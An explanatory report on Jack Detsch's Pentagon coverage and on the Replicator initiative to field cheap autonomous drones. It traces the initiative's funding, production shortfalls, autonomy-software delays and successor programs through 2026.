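# Jack Detsch's reporting on the Pentagon's adoption of AI and the Replicator drone initiative

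## Who is Jack Detsch, and what was the Pentagon trying to do with AI and drones?

Jack Detsch is a defense reporter at Politico, a Washington news organization. Military Reporters & Editors (2025), a journalists' association, described his beat when it gave him an award. He covers the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War), the military services and the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or for a type of mission. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects he covers. His reporting bears on it because a drone or a piece of AI software reaches a soldier only after officials in those organizations have asked for it, funded it and agreed to use it.

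Early in his career, Detsch was an editorial assistant at The Diplomat, a magazine about Asia, where he wrote about subjects from military problems in South Asia to robotics. He also worked for two public radio stations in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jack Detsch*, a staff biography, he then covered cybersecurity for Passcode, the newspaper's project on security and privacy, and broke stories about the Islamic State's news app and "kill lists". He moved to Washington to write about defense and intelligence, and later became Pentagon correspondent for Al-Monitor, which covers the Middle East. In 2019 the Forum on the Arms Trade gave him an award for his coverage of US policy toward Yemen. Foreign Policy's *Jack Detsch* lists him as a staff writer at the magazine from 2020 to 2024. He was at Politico by 15 April 2025, when he and Daniel Lippman published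 the first article in a series on a Pentagon leak investigation. The series won the 2025 award.

### How the Pentagon buys equipment

A new piece of military equipment normally goes through four stages. First, a combatant command or a service states a need, which the Pentagon calls a requirement, and other offices confirm it. Second, a company or laboratory builds a prototype and the military tests it. Third, the service asks Congress for a budget line, which is money set aside for the equipment. Fourth, once it has the money, the service orders the equipment in quantity, trains its units and hands the equipment over. A "program of record" is an effort that has an approved requirement and its own funding.

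*Move Fast and Scale* (2026), a history of the drone initiative, describes how slowly this goes. Kathleen Hicks, who launched the initiative and was deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to January 2025, wrote it with her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. They were insiders with a record to defend, and their account of the old system is also an argument for their own project. They write that settling a requirement and choosing equipment to meet it can take one to two years because the offices involved act one after another. A combatant command verifies the need, then the Joint Staff (the military staff that serves the country's most senior officers), then a military department, each passing a memo to the next. Testers, information officers, policy staff and budget staff also have a say. A program needs more than one of these offices behind it to succeed, and any of them can stop it.

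The budget process also adds delay. A drone that proved effective in August 2023 would have missed the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2024, which began that October, because the request had already gone to Congress. The next request went to Congress in March 2024 and covered spending from October 2024, so a new budget line would have been about 14 months away even if Congress had acted on time. Congress is often late. Hicks and Sherman count nearly five years between 2011 and the launch of their initiative when the department ran on continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that largely freeze spending at existing amounts and in existing budget lines. Officials can move money from one purpose to another mid-year, which they call reprogramming, but above a set threshold they need Congress's approval.

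People in the defense business usually use "valley of death" to mean the gap between a successful prototype and a funded order in quantity, when a company has a working product but no customer who can pay for a production line. In 2021, Hicks had the department's chief technology officer, Heidi Shyu, map the whole system. The map showed that projects also failed between basic research and advanced development, and between an established program and production on a useful scale. Hicks and Sherman accept that some filtering is necessary, but they object that good products failed too and that established suppliers had an unfair advantage over newcomers.

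The Pentagon can move fast when enough people want it to. Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, pushed tens of thousands of mine-resistant trucks into Iraq and Afghanistan. Troops riding in them had about 75 percent fewer casualties than those in Humvees. The program used proven technology, kept its requirements to a minimum, and ran production, testing and delivery to units at the same time. But a former manager of the program said it had depended on constant support from the top and an almost unlimited budget, which most programs never get. Hicks wanted comparable speed in peacetime, with newer technology and without the wartime money.

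### The two technology offices

Two offices were supposed to help the Pentagon take up new technology faster, and both appear throughout the story of its drones.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is responsible for data, AI policy and AI tools across the department. Hicks ordered its creation in December 2021. *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (Department of Defense, 2022), which collects her founding memos, explains that many parts of the department had made progress with data and AI but that their work needed closer coordination. The new office absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the data-analysis program Advana, and took charge of the Defense Digital Service and the work of the chief data officer. It began limited operations in February 2022 and, according to the department, was formally established on 1 June.

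Hicks gave the CDAO the job of writing strategy and policy, removing obstacles to the use of AI, and building the digital infrastructure on which the services and commands could develop and run their own tools. The CDAO could also spread proven tools, but only selectively. This can be enough for office software. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Organization* reports that GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff access to generative AI, reached a million users in 2026. Weapons are harder because, even if the CDAO helps build software that recognizes targets, a service still has to install it on its own drones and train people to operate the two together.

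The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys and adapts commercial technology. Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened it in Silicon Valley in 2015 to reach companies that rarely worked with the military and disliked its contracts. Since 2016, its main tool has been a competition in which companies propose solutions to a problem the DIU publishes. The winners get prototype contracts under a legal authority that bypasses many of the usual federal purchasing rules. Owen West, the unit's director since January 2026, told a House subcommittee in *Prepared Remarks by Owen West* (2026) that this process can take technology from a request for solutions to first use in the field within months.

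In April 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had the DIU's director report directly to him and gave the job to Doug Beck, a former Apple executive. Congress let the unit choose whether to spend part of its money on research, purchases or maintenance, a freedom few Pentagon offices have. The DIU still has no forces of its own to equip. West testified that the unit shows a faster method works, then depends on the services to deliver at scale. Both offices have since lost some independence, as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, took control of them in August 2025, according to Breaking Defense.

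### Replicator

By mid-2023, Hicks had spent two years on process reform. In June her innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that she instead have the department's senior leaders work on delivering one type of equipment quickly. A visible success might persuade people who would not be won over by more process reform. Hicks and Shanaberger first called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing."

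Hicks chose uncrewed systems. Hicks and Sherman say the services had resisted them for decades. Their examples include a Navy project for a carrier-based scout and strike drone that ended up as a refueling tanker. The American drone industry was also weak, because the Chinese company DJI had nearly monopolized the commercial market for small drones. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would direct a war with China, had recently told Hicks how it could use such systems.

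She announced the result, the Replicator initiative, at a defense industry conference in Washington on 28 August 2023. She said China's biggest military advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023) reported that she proposed keeping the United States' large, expensive platforms and adding others that were "small, smart, cheap, and many," rather than matching China ship for ship. These would be harder for an enemy to plan for and hit, put fewer Americans in the line of fire, and be much faster to update than a warship or a fighter jet.

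The department's term for such equipment was "all-domain attritable autonomy." "All-domain" means in the air, at sea, on land and in space. An autonomous system is a drone, boat or vehicle that can carry out some or all of its task without a person steering it. An attritable system is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in combat. The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) adds that it must be good enough to matter on the missions where it might be lost. According to the same article, the Air Force had begun to prefer the term "affordable mass" because "attritable" suggested too much willingness to lose the systems.

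The drones would need AI to operate autonomously. One operator per drone is workable for a few dozen aircraft, but less so for thousands, and an enemy can jam the radio links that remote pilots rely on. Hicks said the systems should keep working together even when communications were poor or cut off. The War Zone expected that, besides steering, AI would have to coordinate different types of drone in a swarm and sort the data from their many sensors, ideally on board so that the data didn't overload the available bandwidth. People use "swarm" loosely for any large group of drones used together, whether or not software coordinates them, so the word alone is not evidence of AI. On weapons, Hicks promised to follow the department's existing policy of responsible and ethical use, which The War Zone took as a sign that humans might still make the decisions about lethal force.

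Hicks gave the department 18 to 24 months to field "multiple thousands" of these systems in more than one domain. The later deadline was August 2025, the date given in Air University's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*. She gave no exact number and named no systems. At the conference she spoke of getting the drones produced and into the hands of warfighters, so signed contracts or drones in a warehouse would not meet the goal.

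Nine days later, Hicks gave a second speech to explain how Replicator would work. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she said the Pentagon would use existing budget lines and legal powers to speed up projects that the services had already begun. She said Replicator was not a new program of record, would create no new bureaucracy, and would need no new money in fiscal year 2024.

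In July 2023 the Senate committee that controls defense spending objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start new projects outside the annual budget cycle. It also preferred that the services, rather than the defense secretary's staff, run acquisitions. Hicks's team therefore had little choice but to plan around money it could find or move, an estimated $500 million for the first year, and to leave each purchase with a service. Hicks also had her own reason to accept this arrangement. Gates had run some of his urgent projects centrally, and she thought such efforts had little lasting effect on the offices that do the buying.

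The DIU therefore had the unusual role of managing Replicator without owning most of what the initiative bought. Hicks called it the "engine room." Its staff brought together the people who had to agree to a project and took unresolved issues to someone senior enough to decide. Beck chaired a working group that met about once a month. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led the group above it, the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which met every quarter. Officials from a command, the Joint Staff and a service could confirm a requirement on one secure call, rather than sending a memo from one to the next over several weeks as they would have before.

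*Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), describes three steps for choosing systems. Officials first worked with Indo-Pacific Command to identify the missions where cheap autonomous systems would help. They then surveyed the services' existing projects and nominated the best candidates. Finally, they scored the candidates against a set of criteria to decide which to accelerate first. For needs that no existing project met, the DIU planned to invite proposals from companies, starting with uncrewed aircraft in December 2023.

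The Pentagon deliberately kept much of this out of public view. Hicks told the August conference that it would be "cagey" about details, above all toward China. She had also been guarded inside the Pentagon, fearing that officials who knew the subject in advance would delay the plan or water it down. Before the launch, the services and commands approved a charter for the steering group that committed them to work on one urgent military problem at a time in 18-month sprints. The charter did not mention drones or the name Replicator.

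The name Replicator referred both to producing drones in quantity and to Hicks's wish for the department to repeat the method on other problems. The second round came in the Department of Defense's *Replicator 2 Direction and Execution*, a memo Austin signed on 27 September 2024 on defending the most important military bases and large gatherings of troops against small drones. Friedland (2024) recalled in *DOD Announces Replicator 2, Counter-Drone Defenses the Focus* that an Iranian-made drone had killed three US service members at a base in Jordan that January, apparently after flying in undetected. Austin had commanded troops in Iraq, and according to Hicks and Sherman, he saw cheap drones as a successor to the roadside bombs that had killed and maimed many soldiers there.

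This time Hicks and Grady consulted the services and commands before Austin picked the subject. Austin divided the work much as before, giving the DIU primary responsibility for the effort and leaving most of the development, production and fielding to the military departments. Hicks's deadline had run from the day of her speech, when she had no new money, but Austin asked for "meaningfully improved" protection within 24 months of Congress approving the funds.

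## What did Detsch report about the Pentagon's use of AI and drones?

Searches have found no article about Replicator, the CDAO or the DIU under Detsch's byline. His closest known reports date from March to May 2024, when he was at Foreign Policy and Replicator was less than a year old. They cover American industry's ability to build weapons in quantity and soldiers' ability to use drones and robots once they had them, both of which the initiative depended on. He mostly covered other subjects. The photographs on his articles from the following summer and autumn, collected on his Foreign Policy author page, mainly show Israel's wars, Ukraine's leaders and meetings at the United Nations.

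### Ammunition shortages, March 2024

Detsch (2024), in *The U.S. Military Is Running Short on Ammunition—and So Is Ukraine*, quoted Jeffrey Nadaner, a former US defense official, on the American defense industry's limited capacity. Nadaner said that "the system can't produce much" and that the United States and its allies could not build enough shells, ships or submarines. He said China, North Korea, Iran and Russia had few such problems and were producing "unbelievable quantities."

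Hicks had launched Replicator seven months earlier out of a similar worry about China's advantage in mass. Nadaner's complaint partly supports her choice of cheap drones, since a small drone doesn't need a shipyard. But factories still have to build thousands of them, and the American drone industry was weak too. If the whole system was the problem, as he said, it would also affect a new type of weapon. His remark is sweeping, though, and shells, submarines and small drones come from very different production lines.

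### Robots and drones at Fort Irwin, April 2024

In April 2024, Detsch posted a thread about a visit to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where Army units fight mock battles against soldiers who play the enemy. He described soldiers training against drone swarms and learning to hide the signals from their phones. A phone sends out radio signals even when nobody is making a call, and an enemy who detects them may be able to locate a unit and attack it with drones or artillery.

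His thread mentioned "105 drone swarms," which could mean 105 separate swarms or swarms of 105 drones each. Task & Purpose's *Video of US soldiers training against drone swarm offers glimpse at future* described earlier training at the center, under Brig. Gen. Curtis Taylor, in which soldiers fought off a single swarm of 40 armed drones, so a swarm of 105 would have been a big increase. Under either reading, the phrase doesn't show whether software was coordinating the drones or people were flying them one by one.

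The thread also promoted a Foreign Policy feature about an exercise in which the Army attacked with robots. The technology news site Slashdot quoted the feature at length, without naming its author, in *Will America's Next Soldiers Be Machines?*. The feature follows Lt. Isaac McCurdy, whose infantry platoon played the enemy in a fictional city called Ujen. A handful of eight-wheeled robots carrying heavy weapons drove in and shot up the houses where his side was hiding. Drones that had been circling for hours hovered over the platoon and dropped foam footballs on it to simulate bombs. Robot dogs then searched houses to make sure they were clear.

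McCurdy said that a human enemy reacts when someone shoots back, whereas a robot may carry a weapon too big for a soldier to lift, and "it's not going to just die when you shoot a center mass." He had faced the machines himself, so his account is good evidence that they were unnerving. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform in a war, because the people shooting at them weren't using real bullets.

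The Army wanted to put a robot in the most dangerous place on the battlefield instead of a 19-year-old private just out of basic training. According to the feature, dirty, dull and dangerous jobs like this had killed hundreds, and probably thousands, of the more than 7,000 US service members who died in two decades of war in the Middle East. Gen. James Rainey led Army Futures Command, which plans the service's future forces and equipment. Defense News' *The robots are coming* (2024) quoted his slogan from the March exercise, "We will never again trade blood for first contact." He wanted robots to be the ones there when two forces first meet and start shooting.

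Several Army leaders told the magazine they expected almost every unit, down to the smallest foot patrol, to soon have drones overhead for scouting, protection and attack. The Army was also considering a proposal to add a platoon of robots, equivalent to 20 to 50 human soldiers, to its armored brigade combat team, a tank-heavy formation of several thousand people.

The feature also reported that officials at Fort Irwin once jammed their own side, and a swarm of drones fell out of the sky. Jamming floods the frequencies a drone uses for control or navigation with noise, so a jammer aimed at the enemy can also cut off friendly aircraft nearby. Hicks had said that Replicator's systems should keep working together when communications failed, which the drones at Fort Irwin evidently could not do.

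The robots had not yet been tested with live ammunition or in colder temperatures. Dropping a foam football on a platoon shows that a drone can find and accurately target it, but not that the drone would survive being shot at on the way. The army tested the robots in a desert, but it might have to fight in Korea or northern Europe, where cold weather can drain their batteries.

According to the article, the Army did not want to replace all its troops with machines, but it did want an edge before its Chinese and Russian rivals had one. That rivalry explains the hurry, but it doesn't resolve the jamming or the missing tests. Army leaders told Defense News that mixed units of people and machines would need a network that worked and was easy to use, protection against cyberattacks, and the right amount of autonomy, which depends on AI. With too little autonomy, the Army needs an operator and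 a radio link for every robot, while with too much, soldiers have to trust a heavily armed machine to make decisions that they cannot check in time.

The setting was also unusually favorable. The U.S. Army's *Promising experiment signals future integration of advanced tech into Army units* describes a demonstration within Project Convergence, a large experiment that the Army runs with the other services and allies. Rainey and the Army's chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, were there on 18 March, discussing new command systems with companies. Ordinary units have fewer resources. According to DroneXL (2026), when the 82nd Airborne Division trained at Fort Irwin in September 2025, one of its commanders wanted 42 drones in the air at once and got four, although those four helped find the targets for 44 percent of the mortar rounds fired.

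### Shells or future weapons, May 2024

In May 2024, Detsch returned to the subject of factories in posts about his reporting. They covered the defense industry's choice between making more artillery shells and investing in future weapons, as well as bottlenecks in supplies such as rocket motors.

Companies take a risk whether they make shells or future weapons. Ukraine needed shells immediately, but a new shell plant takes time to build and may stand idle if orders stop when the war ends. Future weapons could bring in decades of work or never get past the prototype (the "valley of death"). A company that pays for a drone production line itself before the Pentagon has placed a large order is betting that the order will come. Hicks could tell companies that the department wanted thousands of drones, but with no new money in the first year, she couldn't offer them much certainty about what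 would follow.

Even artillery shells, a much older technology, were hard to make quickly. Four former workers told ProPublica that robots at a new General Dynamics artillery plant near Dallas kept catching fire in the summer of 2024. The robots got soaked in oil while moving steel blocks heated to 1,800 degrees.

Few American companies make the rocket motors that propel most of the military's missiles, so a missile factory with plenty of money and workers can still end up waiting for motors. Most small drones use propellers instead of rocket motors. The shortage therefore somewhat strengthens the case for drones, which could add firepower without competing for those motors. But small drones have bottlenecks too, because China dominates the production of many of their batteries, electric motors and other parts.

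### How he reports

The Fort Irwin feature begins with a lieutenant, McCurdy, in the middle of a mock battle and turns to the generals' plans later. This order gives readers some basis for judging the plans, because McCurdy had just fought the machines that the Army's leaders hoped to buy. Detsch's ammunition story depends instead on a former official, Nadaner. Such a source knows the system from inside and can be blunter than someone who still works there, but no longer has to defend a budget or deliver a result.

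Nadaner states his criticism outright in one story, while the most damaging details in the Fort Irwin story are facts about the exercise, such as the falling drones and the tests nobody had run, that readers can understand without a critic's interpretation. Detsch also reported the self-inflicted jamming there, although reporters at military demonstrations rely on their hosts for access and six generals and several colonels were watching this one.

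Most of the feature's forecasts come from Army leaders and are worded as hopes or beliefs. But the feature states outright, without attributing the prediction to an official, that "it won't be long" before the United States sends ground robots into battle alongside soldiers, even though the robots it describes had not yet fired a live round.

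## Were the doubts about Replicator borne out?

Based on public evidence, the Pentagon missed Replicator's deadline by a wide margin. Hicks had promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but the military had received hundreds by then. Critics who doubted that industry could build enough were right about the deadline, and those who worried about software were largely right. Those who thought Hicks would never find the money were mostly wrong, although the money came late.

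### Money

Replicator had no budget line of its own when Hicks announced it, and one defense company executive dismissed it as "baseless PR spin." The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes military analyst Bill Greenwalt, who told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that the Pentagon could meet a timetable like Replicator's only in very limited circumstances, and only outside the normal budget rules. Rep. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the hearing, feared that Hicks would take the money from long-range anti-ship missiles and other weapons for the Pacific.

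Hicks replied that Replicator would complement those missiles and that "it is not a lot of money." According to Hicks and Sherman, her staff looked instead for "clean sources," accounts where spending was slower than planned and there was money to spare. Aditi Kumar, the DIU's former principal deputy director, gave a similar explanation in *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Brookings' transcript of a panel discussion. She said the team believed the department had enough money and only needed to move some of it.

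That took longer than the team had planned, because Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget in March 2024, six months late. In the meantime, the department asked to reprogram $300 million from fiscal 2023. Four committees would normally review such a request. Senate appropriators took a quicker route by cancelling the funding in the accounts the Pentagon had offered and putting the money into the 2024 defense bill for Replicator. Congress publicly acknowledged only "more than $200,000,000," spread across budget lines it did not identify, so that China could not work out which drones the Pentagon was buying.

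The figure of roughly $500 million for fiscal 2024 comes from adding the $300 million request and the $200 million appropriation, which the Congressional Research Service lists separately. The two amounts may overlap, since Hicks and Sherman describe the bill as drawing on the same accounts as the request. They also say the real total was higher than the one Congress acknowledged. The $500 million figure is probably about right, because Hicks said in March 2024 that Replicator would cost about $1 billion over two years, split roughly equally.

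Funding problems got worse in the second year. The Pentagon asked for another $500 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defense budget for that year. A separate law in July 2025, less than two months before the deadline, included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Hicks had also told anyone proposing hardware for the second batch of systems to pay for it themselves.

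The money was real, so the executive was wrong. Greenwalt was closer to the truth, because nearly seven months of the 24-month schedule had passed before Congress settled the first year's funding, and even that took unusual help from the appropriators. Gallagher's fear is harder to check while the budget lines are secret, but after a classified briefing he told a reporter that Replicator was "moving in the right direction."

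### Production

At the same hearing, Clark (2023), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, testified that there was "little evidence" that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of useful systems in two years. He argued that companies had little reason to expand their factories because the Pentagon had bought so few drones, and that some had invested anyway and lost money or left the business. Detsch raised the same problem in his stories about shells and rocket motors.

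In 2022, William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, suggested testing innovation projects by asking how many units they would deliver and what each would cost. Hicks said Replicator would deliver "multiple thousands" but did not publish a cost per unit. If $1 billion had bought 3,000 systems, the average would have been about $330,000 each, including the software. But 3,000 is a guess, and a drone boat costs far more than a small scout aircraft.

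A later Army program is much easier to judge this way because Congress has a number to hold the Army to. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that the Army planned to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. The lower price doesn't make the Army's drones better value, since many of Replicator's weapons were larger and more capable.

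Hicks said in January 2025 that Replicator was "on track," and Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary that month, later told Congress that it had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of drones. The best public count comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who ran the first round of Replicator at the DIU until early summer 2025. He told the Brookings panel that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left. Thousands more were on contract and still in production.

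The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. It attributed this to one former official and cited the Brookings event, so its figure rests on Allen's count, which stopped about two months before the deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) has slightly broader support, from several current and former officials who also spoke of hundreds. When the reporter asked the Pentagon, an official wrote of the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" and declined to give any numbers.

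Classification makes a firm verdict impossible. The Pentagon has named only some of the systems, among them the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Allen expects a full unclassified history to be many years away. Hicks and Sherman, who left in January 2025, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by August and that the department may have met the goal since. Still, reaching thousands on time would have required a huge jump in the last two months. The department was eager to call the program a success and could probably have announced a total without revealing much about the individual systems, so its silence suggests the total was disappointing.

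Some of the shortfall was a choice. Kumar said Replicator had backed new companies that might not reach hundreds or thousands of units within two years, because the Pentagon wanted more suppliers in the long run. If Hicks had cared only about the number of units, she could have put more of the money into systems closer to mass production. Even those were not yet being made in large numbers. Kumar recalled, without being certain, that the manufacturer was still making Switchblades "in the single digits" when Replicator took them up. Wind and wildfires in Southern California also shut down some of the manufacturer's production in early 2025.

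Clark was right about the two years. The thousands of drones on contract are some evidence against the more pessimistic view that American companies couldn't build them at all. But what counts as a large number has changed since 2023. Ukraine uses as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month, by outside estimates, and Allen himself thought US ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

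### Software and use in combat

Clark worried less about production than about whether the drones would deter China. He argued that larger numbers alone would do little, because China would be fighting close to home and could deploy targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. In his view, the United States would have to gain its advantage by using drones in ways that China didn't expect.

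Clark compared the problem to automating a warehouse. A company can try to build a robot to do everything a human worker does, which is expensive and has mostly failed, or it can buy simple robots that carry shelves to a person, who picks out the items, and reorganize the work around them. Clark thought the Pentagon was too often trying the first approach by asking for drones with the range, speed and defenses of crewed ships and aircraft. He suggested that an Air Force drone could be ready sooner if it only had to jam enemy electronics, rather than fight through air defenses to bomb a target. The second approach depends on commanders working out what they want the drones to do, and critics thought the Pentagon was buying hardware before it had settled that.

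Gen. David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, argued for buying early. He told the Brookings panel that troops given a "60% solution" will discover what works. His argument has some merit, since soldiers can't develop tactics for a drone they have never flown. Replicator largely followed his approach, with the regional commands working on how to use the drones while the services bought them. Members of Congress were still asking for details of how the military planned to fight with the drones.

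Allen's account of one Army brigade supports both men's views. Its commander had no modern drones when he took over, then received Switchblades and two types of scout drone through Replicator. In May 2025 he reported that they had been among his most lethal weapons in recent exercises, but his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

Getting drones from different makers to work together was harder. If one company's scout drone finds a target and another company's drone has to attack it, shared software must read the scout's report, pick a drone that is close enough and armed, and send it an order in a format it can process. The software also has to keep working when the enemy jams the connection. Without it, each type of drone needs its own operators, who have to pass messages to one another during a battle. Kumar said that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not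 that helpful" to a commander trying to direct them all.

The Pentagon took this seriously, hiring seven companies to work on autonomy and command software, building libraries of data and running increasingly difficult tests. But it started late. Hicks approved the first hardware in December 2023 and troops began receiving it in May 2024, but the department did not announce details of the second tranche, which emphasized software, until that November. That left nine months to connect a mixed fleet of boats and aircraft, which was very little time. In August 2025 Kumar said the tests were still going on and "they're blowing up some boats." She meant this as a sign of healthy risk-taking, and it may have been, but the software was evidently unfinished when the deadline arrived. A month later The Wall Street Journal cited delays as one reason the Pentagon had moved Replicator to a new organization.

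The jamming that brought down friendly drones in the Fort Irwin feature also remains a concern, though the second tranche included communications meant to withstand it. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed bad weather and the long distances of the Pacific among its open questions. Adm. Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were practicing with it "in secure spaces." The main customer's use of the drones is encouraging, but outsiders can't see how well they perform.

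### Did Replicator change how the Pentagon buys?

Hicks and Sherman defend the initiative mainly as an example of faster buying, writing that Replicator "was never just about buying drones." Their best evidence is the first round of selections, in which officials confirmed what the commands needed and chose systems between late September and December 2023, instead of taking the usual year or two. By November 2024 the department had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry. Allen adds that Replicator helped the Navy order uncrewed boats from new suppliers.

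These are real improvements, but they come early in the process, before the "valley of death." DefenseScoop reported that in August 2025 a DIU official, Sarah Pearson, called Replicator a "prototype effort" that her unit was handing over to the services. That description fits poorly with the project's purpose, which was to get past the prototype stage.

Hicks and Sherman also point out that the Trump administration continued the initiative. By their own estimate, the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought. This is weaker evidence of Replicator's influence, because the war in Ukraine would have pushed almost any administration to buy more drones.

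The new administration also reversed Hicks's decision to leave each purchase with a service. Hegseth put most drone programs under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo signed on 29 June and published on 1 July. The manager can direct the services' drone budgets, set common technical standards, decide when a system is ready for mass production and stop its delivery to troops. The largest acquisition programs and the Navy's medium-sized drone boat are exempt.

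Hegseth wrote that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale." The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), announcing a similar office that August, attributed slow deliveries to years of fragmented requirements and buying practices. New leaders often blame their predecessors, so neither statement is neutral. But if the services had learned to cooperate as Hicks hoped, Hegseth would have had less reason to take so much control away from them.

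Hegseth did fix one problem that had slowed Replicator. The DIU had no authority to decide what was secret, so it had to wait for another office to write the classification rules. The new manager can make those decisions. Many of the job's other deadlines, including one to list every existing drone program within 90 days, start only when someone is appointed. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss* reports that a spokesperson would not say whether there was even an interim director.

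### The $54.6 billion request

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command, took over Replicator's first round in 2025. At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance effort focused on small drones that a pilot flies through a video feed, while DAWG would lead on larger ones that destroy themselves in an attack.

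DAWG had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation gave the department more time to spend the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

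Less than a third of the $53.6 billion would buy drones. Oliverio breaks it down into $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for software and other work on getting drones to work together, and $4.3 billion for staff and institutions.

Congress was much more willing to provide the $1 billion. The House Appropriations Committee included that amount for DAWG in its 2027 defense bill, which would more than quadruple the group's budget but is less than 2 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. MeriTalk reported that the wider plan to rely on a $350 billion reconciliation package was still disputed when the bill went to the full House. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another such package for defense. Two days later Emil Michael,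 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, that without one the department would have to decide how many of its expensive weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones, the kind of trade Hicks had promised Gallagher she would never make.

In October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, though Oliverio cautions that this may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion. The regular bills were late as well. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in September that Congress had not passed the annual defense policy bill, in which the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported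 on 19 November that a Republican-led committee had criticized the Pentagon's reliance on reconciliation for its missile defense program. Most of DAWG's request depended on the same procedure, although the committee's criticism was not about drones.

### AI in the rest of the department

AI software has spread fastest in office work, although GenAI.mil's million users may not all use it much, or for anything important. In January 2026 Hegseth made AI the first big test of a faster way of buying technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. His plan includes wider access to computing power and data. Data has long been an obstacle, and Hicks and Sherman complain that the department's is often poor and locked away in separate offices. Slow software updates are another obstacle. Allen said the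 Ukrainians update software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically takes months or years, and a drone that can't get a quick update may be useless once the enemy learns to jam it. AI for directing groups of drones is further behind than the office tools. In April 2026, eight months after Replicator's deadline, Hurst said DAWG was still working with companies to test it.
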